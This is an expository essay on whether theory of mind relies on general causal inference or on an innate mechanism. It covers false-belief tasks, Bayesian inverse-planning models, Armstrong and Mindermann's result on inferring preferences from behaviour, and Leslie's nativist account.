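# Modelling Other Minds by General Reasoning

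## The question and the terms it needs

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states. Psychologists and philosophers have studied it intensively since the late 1970s but still disagree about what kind of cognitive mechanisms it depends on.

Two ordinary cases illustrate the disagreement. In the first, a mechanic turns the key of a car, hears the starter motor spin without the engine catching, and infers that no fuel is reaching the cylinders. The mechanic can't see the blocked fuel line, and so works backward from the engine's behaviour to a hidden cause. In the second, a friend watches a girl called Sally search a basket for her chocolate, which is now in a box beside it. The friend infers that Sally still thinks the chocolate is in the basket. The friend also works backward from behaviour to a cause, since a belief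 is at least as hidden as a blocked fuel line.

People may have one general ability to infer hidden causes, which they use to understand both engines and each other. They may instead be born with machinery specifically for thinking about minds. Or they may understand other people by imagining being in their place, which they cannot do with an engine. Which explanation is right matters for artificial intelligence because engineers build AI systems without the social machinery that evolution may have given humans. If general inference is enough to understand people, such a system could learn to predict them well without any of the concern for others that usually accompanies this skill in humans.

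### The false-belief task

A false-belief task tests whether someone can predict what another person will do when that person's belief about the world is wrong. The standard version is the story of Sally and Anne, described in Bloom and German's *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (2000). Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the chocolate or, in some versions, where she thinks it is. The right answer is the basket. Experimenters usually add control questions, such as where the chocolate really is and where it was at the start, to check that the child has followed the story.

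The design comes from Wimmer and Perner's *Beliefs about beliefs* (1983). Its best-known character is Maxi, a boy whose mother moves his chocolate from a cupboard to a drawer while he is out playing. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the procedure for use with autistic children, creating the Sally and Anne version.

The belief has to be false because a correct prediction based on a true belief would not show whether the child had thought about Sally's mind. Bloom and German trace this reasoning to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, who in 1978 were commenting on a paper about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Suppose Anne had left the chocolate in the basket. A child could correctly predict that Sally will look there by thinking about what Sally believes, or by remembering where the chocolate is and assuming that people go where the things they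 want are. Once Anne has moved the chocolate to the box, a child who tracks Sally's belief will say "basket" and a child who reports the facts will say "box".

Wimmer and Perner tested children between three and nine years old on two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly in both, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains few of the mistakes, since children in the middle group who answered wrongly had forgotten the object's first location only about a fifth of the time. Wimmer and Perner then continued the story, with the character wanting either to deceive a rival about the object or to tell a friend the truth. A character with a false belief who tries to lie will send the rival to where the object really is. Of the children who had answered the search question correctly, 85% worked this out,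 which suggests that they were reasoning from the belief rather than choosing the right box by chance.

Hundreds of experiments followed. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children of two and a half were wrong more than 80% of the time. Children did reliably worse than guessing up to about 41 months, were right about half the time at 44 months, and did reliably better than guessing from 48 months. The odds of a correct answer roughly tripled with each year of age, so a typical group would go from 50% correct at 44 months to about 75% a year later. The youngest children's wrong answers were the ones a child would give by reporting the facts.

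These ages change little when experimenters vary the details of the task. It made no detectable difference whether the character was a doll or a real person, or whether the question was about where the character would look or what they would think. Presenting the switch as a deliberate trick raised scores, but by a similar amount at every age. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief itself changes in the preschool years.

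Bloom and German are more cautious about what the task measures. A child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, resist saying where the chocolate actually is, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. A three-year-old could fail on any of these. Younger children also seem to keep track of what other people know. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When they later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards the shelf if the parent had been absent. Failing a false-belief task is therefore weak evidence that a child has no theory of mind, though passing one is good evidence that the child can reason about beliefs.

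### Domain-general, domain-specific and innate

A mental process or a body of knowledge is domain-general if people use it for many kinds of subject matter, such as machines, weather and other people. It is domain-specific if they use it for only one kind, which in this debate is minds. Short-term memory is domain-general, since the mechanic and Sally's friend both need it. Knowing that a clogged filter keeps fuel from reaching an engine is domain-specific, but its domain is engines, not minds.

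A trait is innate if a person develops it without learning it from experience of the thing in question. An innate ability to represent beliefs would still need a healthy, growing brain, but not lessons about beliefs or years of watching people act on them. In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2026) reviews several more elaborate definitions and settles on "unlearned", where learning is any process that extracts information from input according to some set of rules.

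The word "innate" has associations that are not part of this definition. Innate traits can change. Carruthers points out that people have an unlearned dislike of bitter tastes, yet many come to enjoy them. "Innate" also doesn't mean "universal", since children everywhere know that fire is hot but have to learn it. Another philosopher, Paul Griffiths, has argued that talk of innateness blends three ideas: that a trait develops in the same way across many environments, that the whole species has it, and that it is an evolutionary adaptation. Griffiths gives real cases in which only one or two of these hold, and would drop the word. Carruthers keeps it and treats features like these as evidence that a trait is unlearned, which is strongest when several of them occur together.

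Many cognitive scientists have also assumed that innateness and domain specificity go together. Khalidi, in *Innateness and Domain Specificity*, examined arguments from each to the other and found neither convincing. Reading is a clear counterexample, because it is highly specialised in adults but everybody has to learn it.

Literate adults have a small patch in the left visual cortex, the visual word form area, that responds selectively to written words. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so the patch cannot have evolved for reading. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, starting before the first year of school, while the children looked at words, faces, houses, tools and other pictures. As the children learned which letters stand for which sounds, word-selective responses emerged at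 the usual location. Before the children could read, the same tissue had responded weakly to pictures of tools.

Ten children will change in many ways as they grow a year older, so this study alone cannot show that teaching caused the effect. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, therefore ran a randomised trial with five-year-olds. For two weeks, one group was taught letters and the other was taught spoken language. Before the teaching, the future word area showed no preference among words, faces and cars. Afterwards its responses differed between the groups, so the kind of teaching had a causal effect. But most of the difference came from a weaker response to words in the spoken-language group, and the children who had studied letters did not yet have a word-selective area.

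Experience creates the specialisation, but even here wiring that does not depend on reading helps determine its location. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* (Marks, Bouhali and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that in people who never learned to read, the patch responds to letters no more than to faces or objects. It also cites work showing that earlier brain connections predict where the patch will appear, and that its links with language regions are present in the first week of life.

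Heyes and Frith, in *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, compare theory of mind to reading print. They argue that both skills depend on dedicated areas of cortex, and that in the case of print those areas are a product of learning. Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, reject the whole analogy. The comparison does show that a specialised brain region in adults is not enough to prove a skill innate, but it leaves open whether theory of mind develops as reading does. The origin of theory of mind is harder to settle, because writing has a known history and many adults have never learned it, and neither is true of theory of mind.

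### Three separate questions

Disputes about whether theory of mind is "innate" or "general" often conflate three questions: what does the learning, what it learns, and what motivates the learner.

"What learns" concerns the learning process. Carruthers notes that both sides of the innateness debate accept some innate learning mechanisms, because "one cannot, from nothing, learn how to learn." They disagree about whether these mechanisms are few and general or many and specialised. For minds, the question is whether children learn about beliefs in the same way as they learn about doors and dogs, or through a system that contains information about minds before any learning starts.

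"What it learns" concerns the result. After twenty years at work, the mechanic knows a great deal that applies to engines and little else, but nobody supposes that humans are born with an engine faculty. A general process has produced a specialised representation. Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996), in *Rethinking innateness*, suggest that people probably reach most domain-specific outcomes in higher cognition by domain-independent means. A general process may also produce nothing specialised, so that adults represent people with the same kind of model they use for any other complicated system.

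"What motivates" concerns inborn social drives, meaning innate reactions or rewards involving other people, such as wanting to be liked. Such a drive moves a person to act and need not predict anything. It can still affect what a child learns by influencing what the child pays attention to. Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, reviews accounts of autism that rest on this idea. Their proponents suggest that a child who finds faces and voices less rewarding will pay less attention to people, gain less experience of them, and so come to understand beliefs late. The early steps in this explanation are poorly supported. Studies that followed infants from the first year of life found few differences in social attention or reward between those later diagnosed with autism and those who developed typically.

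A person can answer each question independently. Someone might hold that a child keeps watching her parents because she wants to please them, that ordinary learning picks out the regularities in what they do, and that by the age of five she has a body of knowledge that she uses only to reason about beliefs. A critic could agree about the wish to please and the specialised knowledge but still hold that the concept of belief came from an inborn mechanism. Both would expect the child to be sociable and to pass the Sally and Anne task at about four, so observing this cannot decide between them.

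The main views differ in which answers they combine. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who compares understanding a person with understanding an engine, combines general learning and a general model of the world with inborn social drives. Alan Leslie holds that an inborn mechanism specialised for mental states guides learning, so what children learn through it is about minds from the start. *Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023) describes theory-theory as perhaps the dominant view. On this view, children build up specialised knowledge of minds by observing and interacting with the world. Heyes (2020) also expects adults to have specialised mechanisms, but argues that children construct these "cognitive gadgets" through cultural learning, with only subtle help from genetic evolution. Supporters of the social-attention accounts mainly emphasise motivation, and think the understanding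 of belief comes from experience. Simulation theorists fit this scheme least well, because they think that people predict others by drawing on their own thinking and may need little separate knowledge of minds.

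## Modelling people with the same inference used for machines

Byrnes put the general view most directly in the comments under Cameron Berg's essay *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021), which discussed how Byrnes's ideas about the brain might help engineers build AI systems that do what people intend. Berg suggested that theory of mind is basically inverse reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards which actions to take, while the inverse method infers the rewards from the actions. For example, an observer who sees someone take a second bite of chocolate infers that the first was good.

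Byrnes agreed, and compared understanding a person to understanding a car engine. In both cases, people can build a generative model, meaning an internal model of how hidden causes produce what they observe, and adjust it until it fits the evidence. He said two or so autistic people had told him that learning to understand others felt much like this. Since most people wouldn't describe it that way, he thought inverse reinforcement learning was at most part of the explanation for social life.

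Berg suggested that the people Byrnes had met might be exceptions, since autistic people, as he understood it, typically lack ordinary theory of mind. And if autistic people model others as they would an engine, and also have social difficulties, Berg could not see how this counted against inverse reinforcement learning as the usual way people model others. Byrnes replied that many autistic adults pass false-belief tasks when asked, and that those who don't track beliefs unprompted may simply not be interested. He also rejected the contrast between theory of mind and modelling an engine. In his view, theory of mind is roughly building a good generative model of humans, and understanding engines is building a good generative model of engines. Berg seemed to assume that a model of humans needs special ingredients, which Byrnes doubted.

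As an example, he compares the thought "Sally believes the sky is green" with the thought that the engine isn't painted green, but if it were, the paint would soon rub off and get into the engine fluid. To have either thought, a person has to imagine a world that differs from the real one, work something out in it, and relate the result to reality. On this view, a person who can think about what might have been already has most of what they need to think about what somebody else believes.

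The two thoughts differ in that Sally will act on her belief, and may well tell people that the sky is green, while nobody expects the engine to behave as if it were green. The imagined world therefore has to be a cause of real behaviour. A general toolkit can handle this only if it allows one model to be nested inside another and control part of it. Byrnes claims that the human toolkit is rich enough to do this, though he says that he could be wrong and that he can imagine other general toolkits that would not be. He limits his claim to prediction and explanation, because he thinks that inborn social drives account for much of how people react to one another.

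### Children as theorists

Byrnes's argument leaves open how a child would get from a general toolkit to detailed knowledge of minds. Theory-theory, the view that children hold intuitive theories and revise them much as scientists do, offers an answer. Gopnik and Wellman restated this view in *Reconstructing constructivism* (2012). An intuitive theory refers to hidden causes, such as beliefs, supports predictions and answers to "what if" questions, and changes when the evidence goes against it. By repeatedly correcting a rough theory of people, a child could get specialised knowledge from a general method.

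For two decades, the weak point of theory-theory was that nobody could specify how people learn theories. Gopnik and Wellman now take a method from statistics and represent a theory as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each arrow has a probability. Learning means working out which diagram most probably produced the evidence.

Much of their evidence comes from the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", touch it. In one experiment, children saw that block B did nothing alone, that block A set off the machine, and that the machine kept going when B joined A. When asked to stop the machine, children aged two to four took away A and left B. In another experiment, preschoolers saw A and B set off the machine together and also saw A set it off alone, and they became less inclined to call B a blicket.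 Simple association has trouble explaining this, because the trial with A alone gave no direct evidence about B. Children also took account of how common blickets were, as Bayesian reasoning requires.

Four-year-olds also infer causes they cannot see. In one study they watched two puppets that always moved together. The experimenter then moved each puppet by hand while the other stayed still, which showed that neither puppet was moving the other. The children concluded that something else was moving both, and many looked behind the apparatus for it.

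Beliefs and desires are also unseen causes, and Gopnik and Wellman report that children infer them from the same sort of evidence. In a study by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 20-month-olds watched a woman take toy frogs out of a box. For some children, the box contained almost only ducks. The woman left, came back, and held out her hand between a bowl of frogs and a bowl of ducks. Children who had seen her pick frogs from a box of ducks gave her a frog, while those who had seen her pick frogs from a box of frogs were equally likely to give her either toy. So the children treated her picks as a sign of what she wanted only when she was unlikely to have made them by chance.

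The frog study is good evidence that toddlers use general statistical inference to work out what a particular person wants. It is weaker evidence about how they acquired the idea of desire itself, which could have come from an inborn mechanism.

Gopnik and Wellman reply that children can learn the abstract ideas in the same way as the details. They draw on hierarchical Bayesian models, which arrange theories in levels. The lowest level is evidence, such as a woman taking frogs. The next is a specific hypothesis, that this woman likes frogs, and the one above that is a more general theory, for example that different people like different things. The evidence changes the probability of the specific hypotheses, which in turn count as evidence for or against the general theory. Computer simulations have confirmed that learning can happen at all the levels at once, and there is some evidence that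 children learn this way. In one experiment, four-year-olds saw a machine that needed two blocks together to work, or one that needed only a single block. They then applied the rule to a new set of blocks before they knew what any of these did.

If children are shifting probability from one theory to another, their answers should waver during the shift. One study found this when it gave almost 50 preschoolers between 20 and 30 false-belief tasks each. About 65% of the children passed more than three-quarters of the tasks and 30% passed fewer than a quarter, but every child gave some right and some wrong answers. When asked why a character was looking in the wrong place, a typical child might say on one occasion that the character no longer wanted her toy and on another that she thought it was there. Over six weeks, explanations that referred to knowledge and belief became more common. Lapses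 of attention would also produce mixed answers, but they would less easily produce this change in the explanations.

Theory-theory is a claim about how children learn, and it leaves room for innate knowledge. Gopnik and Wellman think that newborns may have innate theories, which they begin to revise in infancy. Byrnes, by contrast, holds that the cortex learns its models from scratch. On both views, learning about minds requires no special process.

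### The same calculation for a battery and a belief

A small numerical example shows how much of the reasoning about people is the same as the reasoning about machines. Bayes' rule describes how to revise an opinion about a hidden cause in light of new evidence. Each possible cause has a prior (how probable it was before the evidence) and a likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if that were the cause). The cause's posterior, its probability after the evidence, is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all the possible causes.

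Suppose a car won't start and the mechanic considers only two causes, a weak battery with a prior of 0.6 and a bad fuel pump with a prior of 0.4. The mechanic switches on the headlights, and they are dim. A weak battery would very probably dim them, so the likelihood is 0.9. A bad pump wouldn't affect them, so they would be dim only for some unrelated reason, and the likelihood is 0.1.

The person in this example is Harold, a character from *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011). He walks to the campus library on a Sunday, when it is closed. An observer considers two explanations, each combining a belief and a desire. Harold may want to borrow a book and believe that the library is open, or he may want to return a book and believe that it is closed, in which case he will head for the drop box outside. The observer gives these explanations priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Then Harold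 pulls at the front door. He would do that with probability 0.9 if he thought the library was open, and 0.1 if he were looking for the drop box.

| Hidden cause | Prior | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak battery | 0.6 | 0.9 (dim lights) | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Bad fuel pump | 0.4 | 0.1 (dim lights) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Wants to borrow, believes it is open | 0.6 | 0.9 (pulls at the door) | 0.54 | 0.93 |
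| Wants to return, believes it is closed | 0.4 | 0.1 (pulls at the door) | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The answers had to match because the same numbers were used in both calculations. Bayes' rule needs no extra term when the hidden cause is a state of mind. Anything special about people has to be included earlier, in the list of causes, the priors and the likelihoods. *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children* models the false-belief task in this way, describing a child's reasoning about a moved object with a Bayesian network, a tool that other scientists use for medical diagnosis.

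A shared rule does not prove a shared mechanism, however. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* quotes the psychologist Fei Xu, who regards Bayesian inference as a type of mechanism that may occur many times in the brain. One copy might be used for language and another for modelling minds. Applying the rule literally also takes far too much computation when a problem has many variables, so a brain would need shortcuts, and different subjects may need different ones. The success of Bayesian models is to be expected if Byrnes is right, but also if the brain has a separate Bayesian device for modelling minds.

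### Where the likelihoods for a person come from

The mechanic's 0.9 comes from knowing that headlights draw their current from the battery. Nobody has comparable knowledge of Harold's inner workings, so the observer's 0.9 comes from assuming that Harold will do what makes sense given what he wants and believes.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, built a theory on this assumption, which they call the principle of rationality. A person plans by going from her beliefs and desires to an action that serves them. An observer who assumes she plans sensibly can reason backwards from the action to the beliefs and desires that would have made it a good choice. The name "inverse planning" follows the description of vision as inverse graphics. A graphics program turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image, and the visual system has to recover the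 scene from the image.

To get numbers out of the assumption, Baker and colleagues need a rule for how reliably people choose well. They use this one:

P(action given belief and desire) is proportional to exp(β × utility)

Utility is how well the action serves the person's desires, minus its downsides for her. The letter β stands for how consistently she picks the better option. She chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best action when β is large. Suppose Sally wants her chocolate and believes it is in the basket, so looking in the basket has a utility of 1 and looking in the box has a utility of 0. With β = 2, the basket gets a weight of exp(2), or about 7.39, and the box gets a weight of exp(0), or 1. The probability that she looks in the basket is 7.39 divided by 8.39, or about 0.88.

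The observer has to assign utilities to Sally's actions according to where she believes the chocolate is. It is really in the box, so looking in the basket will get her nothing. An observer who used the real location would swap the utilities and predict, with the same probability of 0.88, that she will look in the box, which is the three-year-old's answer. Once the utilities are based on Sally's beliefs, the false-belief task needs no further rule.

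The same formula can supply the likelihoods for Harold. With β = 2, one of two options has a probability of 0.9 when its utility is about 1.1 higher than the other's. So an observer who assigns 0.9 to the front door is in effect judging that it is about 1.1 units better than the drop box for someone who wants a book and thinks the library is open.

Inverse planning also has a difficulty that doesn't show up in the battery example, which is that beliefs and desires can trade off against each other. Suppose a book is worth 2 units to Harold and he thinks there is a 90% chance that the library is open. The expected benefit of walking there is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. If he instead thinks there is only a 10% chance, but needs the book so badly that it is worth 18 units, the expected benefit is again 1.8, and the formula gives the walk the same probability. An observer therefore can't tell from the walk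 alone which is true. Baker and colleagues point out that context helps. If Harold turns up at midnight on a Saturday, desperation is a better explanation than it would be at noon on a Tuesday.

Engineers developed similar mathematics while working on a different problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In this method, a program is given observations of someone performing a task and infers rewards that would make the behaviour sensible. The program can then pursue those rewards in new surroundings, where copying the person's movements would fail. Many later versions use the same exponential rule for imperfect choices. The basic form assumes that the person knows the state of the world, so it infers only desires. To solve the Sally and Anne problem, it has to infer beliefs as well.

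### A test against human judgments

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people's judgments match those of a model that infers both beliefs and desires. Sixteen people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology watched simple animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks sometimes visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but the campus has only two parking spots for them. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck as he leaves his office. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, turns back, and eats at the Korean truck.

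Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food, because he passed up the Korean truck in the hope of something better and the Lebanese truck wasn't it. They also conclude that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The inference is striking because the Mexican truck never appears on the screen. An observer who assumed only that people want whatever they walk towards could not make this inference.

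Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. Baker and colleagues then measured the correlation between the average ratings and their model's output, with 1 being a perfect match. Across the seven types of scenario, the correlation was 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. Across all 73 individual scenarios, it was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The best-fitting value of β was 2.5, which describes a student who usually but not always takes the better option.

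The comparison with simpler models is more informative than the fit. One simpler model assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are. It scored 0.72 on desires and did no better than chance on beliefs. Another left out the effort of walking and did about as badly. A third had no beliefs or desires and predicted the ratings from the student's movements towards and away from each spot. It did as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse than any other on desires (0.62).

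The difference between the models was clearer in a second experiment, in which 176 people saw only the student's path and had to work out where three food carts were. The full model reached 0.91 and the movement model 0.61, even though the researchers had refitted the movement model with 48 adjustable weights. The model of a planning agent carried over well to a new kind of question, while cues tuned to one kind did not.

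The experiment used small, simple worlds and adult participants. The researchers also excluded five of the original 78 scenarios because no combination of beliefs and desires could make the student's route sensible. The test therefore covers cases where the assumption of rationality holds, and reveals little about what people do when it fails. People may also give answers close to the model's without going through the same steps. Baker and colleagues present the model as a description of the problem the mind solves, and leave open how the mind solves it. They add that the abilities involved need not be hard-wired, whatever innate capacities they build on. The model is also compatible with an inborn mechanism.

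### Is the assumption of good sense learned?

The whole calculation for Harold and Sally depends on the assumption that people act sensibly. The general view is complete if children learn this assumption by general means, but if it is built in, every inference about a mind relies on at least one piece of inborn knowledge about agents.

Infants show it early, which favours the second answer. As Baker and colleagues report, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others found that infants of six to twelve months expect an agent to take the most efficient route to its goal, and to change its route when an obstacle disappears. The agents in these studies were flat shapes on a screen, which look nothing like a parent. Still, a six-month-old has already seen many people reach for things and may have generalised from them.

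An infant would not need much experience to learn that people move efficiently. It might be choosing between two general theories of how people reach their destinations. In the first, people take the direct route with a probability of 0.88. In the second, they wander, and take the direct route half the time. If the infant sees ten journeys, nine of them direct, that sequence is about 39 times as probable under the first theory as under the second. If the two theories seemed equally likely at the start, the infant should now be nearly certain that people are efficient. The same calculation would work as well for water running downhill, because nothing in it is specific to people.

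Adults' persistent assumption that people are rational is harder to explain by learning alone. Psychologists have found many situations in which people predictably choose badly, and these findings continue to surprise. Baker and colleagues suggest that people over-attribute rationality to themselves and others. An assumption learned from watching people should match their actual behaviour more closely. But Baker and colleagues also suggest how learning could produce this mismatch. People probably do plan well when they walk across a room to get food, and observers may learn the assumption from such cases and then extend it to decisions about pensions and lotteries.

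A more basic problem is that the infant in the example can learn from ten journeys that people go directly to where they end up, but not that this is where they want to be.

### What behaviour leaves open about desire

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this problem into a mathematical result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person using a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation, and represents what she wants. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, bias and foolishness. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

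Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an agent's reward function cannot be inferred from its behaviour without further assumptions, because any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Their one-line proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the given behaviour. For example, if Sally looks in the basket, she may want chocolate, or she may want something unrelated and look in baskets regardless of what she wants.

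The natural response is that the second explanation is silly, and that a good reasoner prefers simple explanations. Much of the paper argues that simplicity doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of a person's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, which sets a minimum length. Three absurd explanations come very close to the minimum:

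- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner is perfect.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the worst action.

A realistic explanation would include what she cares about, her particular biases, and how strong those biases are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes much more information than the behaviour alone, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd explanations. They call this part of their argument a conjecture because nobody has precisely defined a realistic explanation. It also depends on the programming language used to measure length, which they have to assume is a reasonable one.

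Their result about opposites is more secure. If an explanation fits, then reversing every value in the reward function, and reversing the planner so that it seeks what it used to avoid, gives another explanation that fits just as well and is about equally simple. This is also true of the exponential rule from the previous example. Suppose Sally dislikes chocolate, so that finding it is worth 0 and missing it is worth 1, and β is −2, so that she tends to choose what is worse for her. The basket gets a weight of exp(0), or 1, and the box gets exp(−2), or about 0.14. The probability that she looks in the basket is 1 divided by 1.14, which is again about 0.88.

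The ambiguity does not affect predictions of what Sally will do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her behaviour in every situation. All the explanations that fit this behaviour agree about her actions and disagree only about which of them she would regard as a success. A real observer has seen much less and must generalise to new situations, where a compact model of beliefs and desires is more useful than a list of past actions. But the reversed model is just as compact and generalises in the same way. General learning could therefore predict people very well without determining what they want.

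The engine has no counterpart to this. A mechanic who is unsure about the battery can replace it and see if the car starts. Once the mechanic knows what each part does and how the engine will behave, there is no further question of what the engine was trying to achieve. With people there does seem to be a further question of what they were trying to achieve, and everyone has an opinion about the answer.

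Armstrong and Mindermann find it significant that these opinions largely agree. If behaviour and simplicity are not enough to determine what a person wants, yet people still reach similar conclusions about it, they must share some assumptions that are "not learned from observations". An obvious candidate is the principle of rationality, or at least the part of it that sets β above zero.

Asking people what they want does not get around the result, because their answers are also behaviour. "I'd like some chocolate" reveals a desire only to a listener who assumes that speakers tend to say what they mean. Personal experience and teaching look like more promising sources of such assumptions. The theorem concerns an observer who has only another agent's behaviour to go on, but a person also knows what it is like to want chocolate and then go and get it, and she may assume that others are built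 the same way. Teaching could also pass the assumptions on, which would fit Heyes's account of theory of mind as a cultural skill. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so at least some of what people bring to these judgments varies with their upbringing.

How much this problem weakens the general view depends on what the view is used for. The extra assumption is needed to choose Sally a birthday present, because the choice depends on whether she loves chocolate or hates it and perversely seeks it out. It isn't needed to predict where she will look, since she will go to the basket in either case.

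## An inborn mechanism for thinking about minds

If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, people share some assumptions about what others want that they did not learn from watching behaviour. Nativists about theory of mind think evolution supplied much more. They hold that humans are born with a mechanism that gives a child the concept of belief, which the child then uses to learn what particular people believe and when those people are likely to be wrong. Alan Leslie, a psychologist at Rutgers University, developed the best-known version of this view.

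Leslie, Friedman and German compare the concept of belief to concepts of colour in *Core mechanisms in ‘theory of mind’*. Children's visual system makes them see red, and they then learn which things are red. They don't study tomatoes and fire engines and then form a theory that objects have colours. Leslie thinks that a mechanism in the brain similarly supplies the concepts of believing, wanting and pretending, from about the second year of life.

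### How the mechanism and the selection process work

Leslie calls the inborn part the theory-of-mind mechanism. It takes in what a person does and produces a description with three parts: a person, an attitude and a content. Baron-Cohen (1998), in *Does the Study of Autism Justify Minimalist Innate Modularity?*, gives the example of a burglar called Fred. The description "Fred thinks 'the safe is behind the Picasso'" explains why Fred is lifting the painting off the wall even if there is no safe behind it, because the content doesn't have to be true.

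For Sally, the mechanism produces two candidates. Either she thinks the chocolate is in the box, where it really is, or she thinks it is in the basket, where she last saw it. A separate system, the selection process, then settles on one of them:

1. It gives each candidate a starting level of salience, with the true belief highest. Most everyday beliefs are true, so this is a sensible default.
2. It reviews the circumstances. If Sally was out of the room when the chocolate moved, it inhibits the true belief, which means lowering its salience.
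3. It selects whichever candidate is now the most salient.

Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose "box" starts with a salience of 10 and "basket" with 6. A five-year-old can inhibit "box" by 6 points, which leaves it at 4, so "basket" wins. A three-year-old can inhibit "box" by only 3, which leaves it at 7, so the child represents Sally's false belief but does not select it, and says that she will look in the box.

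On this account, children improve because their inhibition gets stronger and they learn more about when people miss things. The account also explains why three-year-olds do better when the experimenter asks where Sally will look *first*. The extra word may draw attention to the basket. If it raised "basket" from 6 to 8, the three-year-old would answer correctly.

Three-year-olds fail the standard test for the concept of belief, and part of the case for crediting them with it anyway comes from pretend play, which Leslie (2005) lists among his original reasons for proposing the mechanism. An 18-month-old who watches her father talk into a banana does not become confused about what bananas are. Leslie thinks she represents him as pretending that the banana is a telephone. This description has the same three parts as a belief, and its content is false.

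The psychologist Josef Perner suggested that young children have only a vaguer concept, "prelief", which covers anyone who acts as if something were so and does not separate pretending from being mistaken. In *Modularity, Development and ‘Theory of Mind’*, Scholl and Leslie (1999) respond with an experiment in which Freeman and Lacohée showed three-year-olds a box of Smarties that turned out to hold a pencil. Most of the children who correctly reported having expected Smarties said they had really believed it, while most of those who wrongly reported having expected a pencil said they had only been pretending. Three-year-olds therefore seem to distinguish believing from pretending, at least when they talk about their own past thoughts.

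### Testing the selection process

Leslie and colleagues tested their account with a harder story. Sally wants to put a piece of fish under one of two boxes, but not the one with a sick kitten under it, because the fish would make the kitten worse. While she is fetching the fish, the kitten moves from the left box to the right. Sally still thinks the kitten is under the left box, so she will put the fish under the right one, where the kitten now is. Only about 35% of the four- and five-year-olds who pass the standard false-belief task predict this correctly.

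In the model that Leslie and colleagues favour, the child's attention starts on the right-hand box, where the kitten really is. Sally's false belief and her wish to avoid the kitten each call for inhibiting that box. If the child added the two inhibitions together, her attention would move to the left-hand box and she would answer wrongly. Leslie and colleagues propose that the inhibitions instead cancel out, so the child's attention stays on the right-hand box.

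If a third, empty box is added, Sally could reasonably go there or to the box that now hides the kitten. The model therefore makes the unusual prediction that children will still name the kitten's box, because nothing has moved their attention away from it. Among six-year-olds who could solve the two-box story, 93% named that box. A rival model, in which children work out the belief first and then apply the desire, predicts that they will name the empty box, which adults do tend to choose.

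Knowledge about minds cannot easily explain the children's preference, because both answers are equally correct. The result is good evidence that inhibition affects how children choose an answer. But these children could already pass false-belief tasks, so the result reveals little about whether younger children have the concept of belief, or how they got it.

Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, doubt that three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks because of weak inhibition. Preschoolers in China and the United States differ in inhibitory control but show no corresponding difference in false-belief scores. Three-year-olds also do no better on versions of the task designed to remove the need to select between answers. And if 15-month-old infants can follow false beliefs, as some looking-time experiments suggest, they too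 must overcome the default, with even less self-control than a three-year-old. Leslie and colleagues' possible answer to this last point is that children acquire the default itself between about 15 and 30 months, as they discover that adults often know about things they have not seen.

### Learning about something nobody can see

Leslie's main argument for an inborn mechanism concerns what any learner would need. It has four premises:

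1. A child can learn about something only if she can notice it.
2. Nobody can see, hear or touch a belief, and a parent cannot point to one.
3. So a child needs some other way of noticing beliefs before she can learn about them.
4. General learning does not provide one.

If all four are true, something inborn must direct the child's attention to beliefs. Leslie and colleagues add that no preschooler has ever discovered electrons or Newton's laws, even though everyone constantly sees their effects. The concept of belief is about as abstract, yet almost every child grasps it without lessons.

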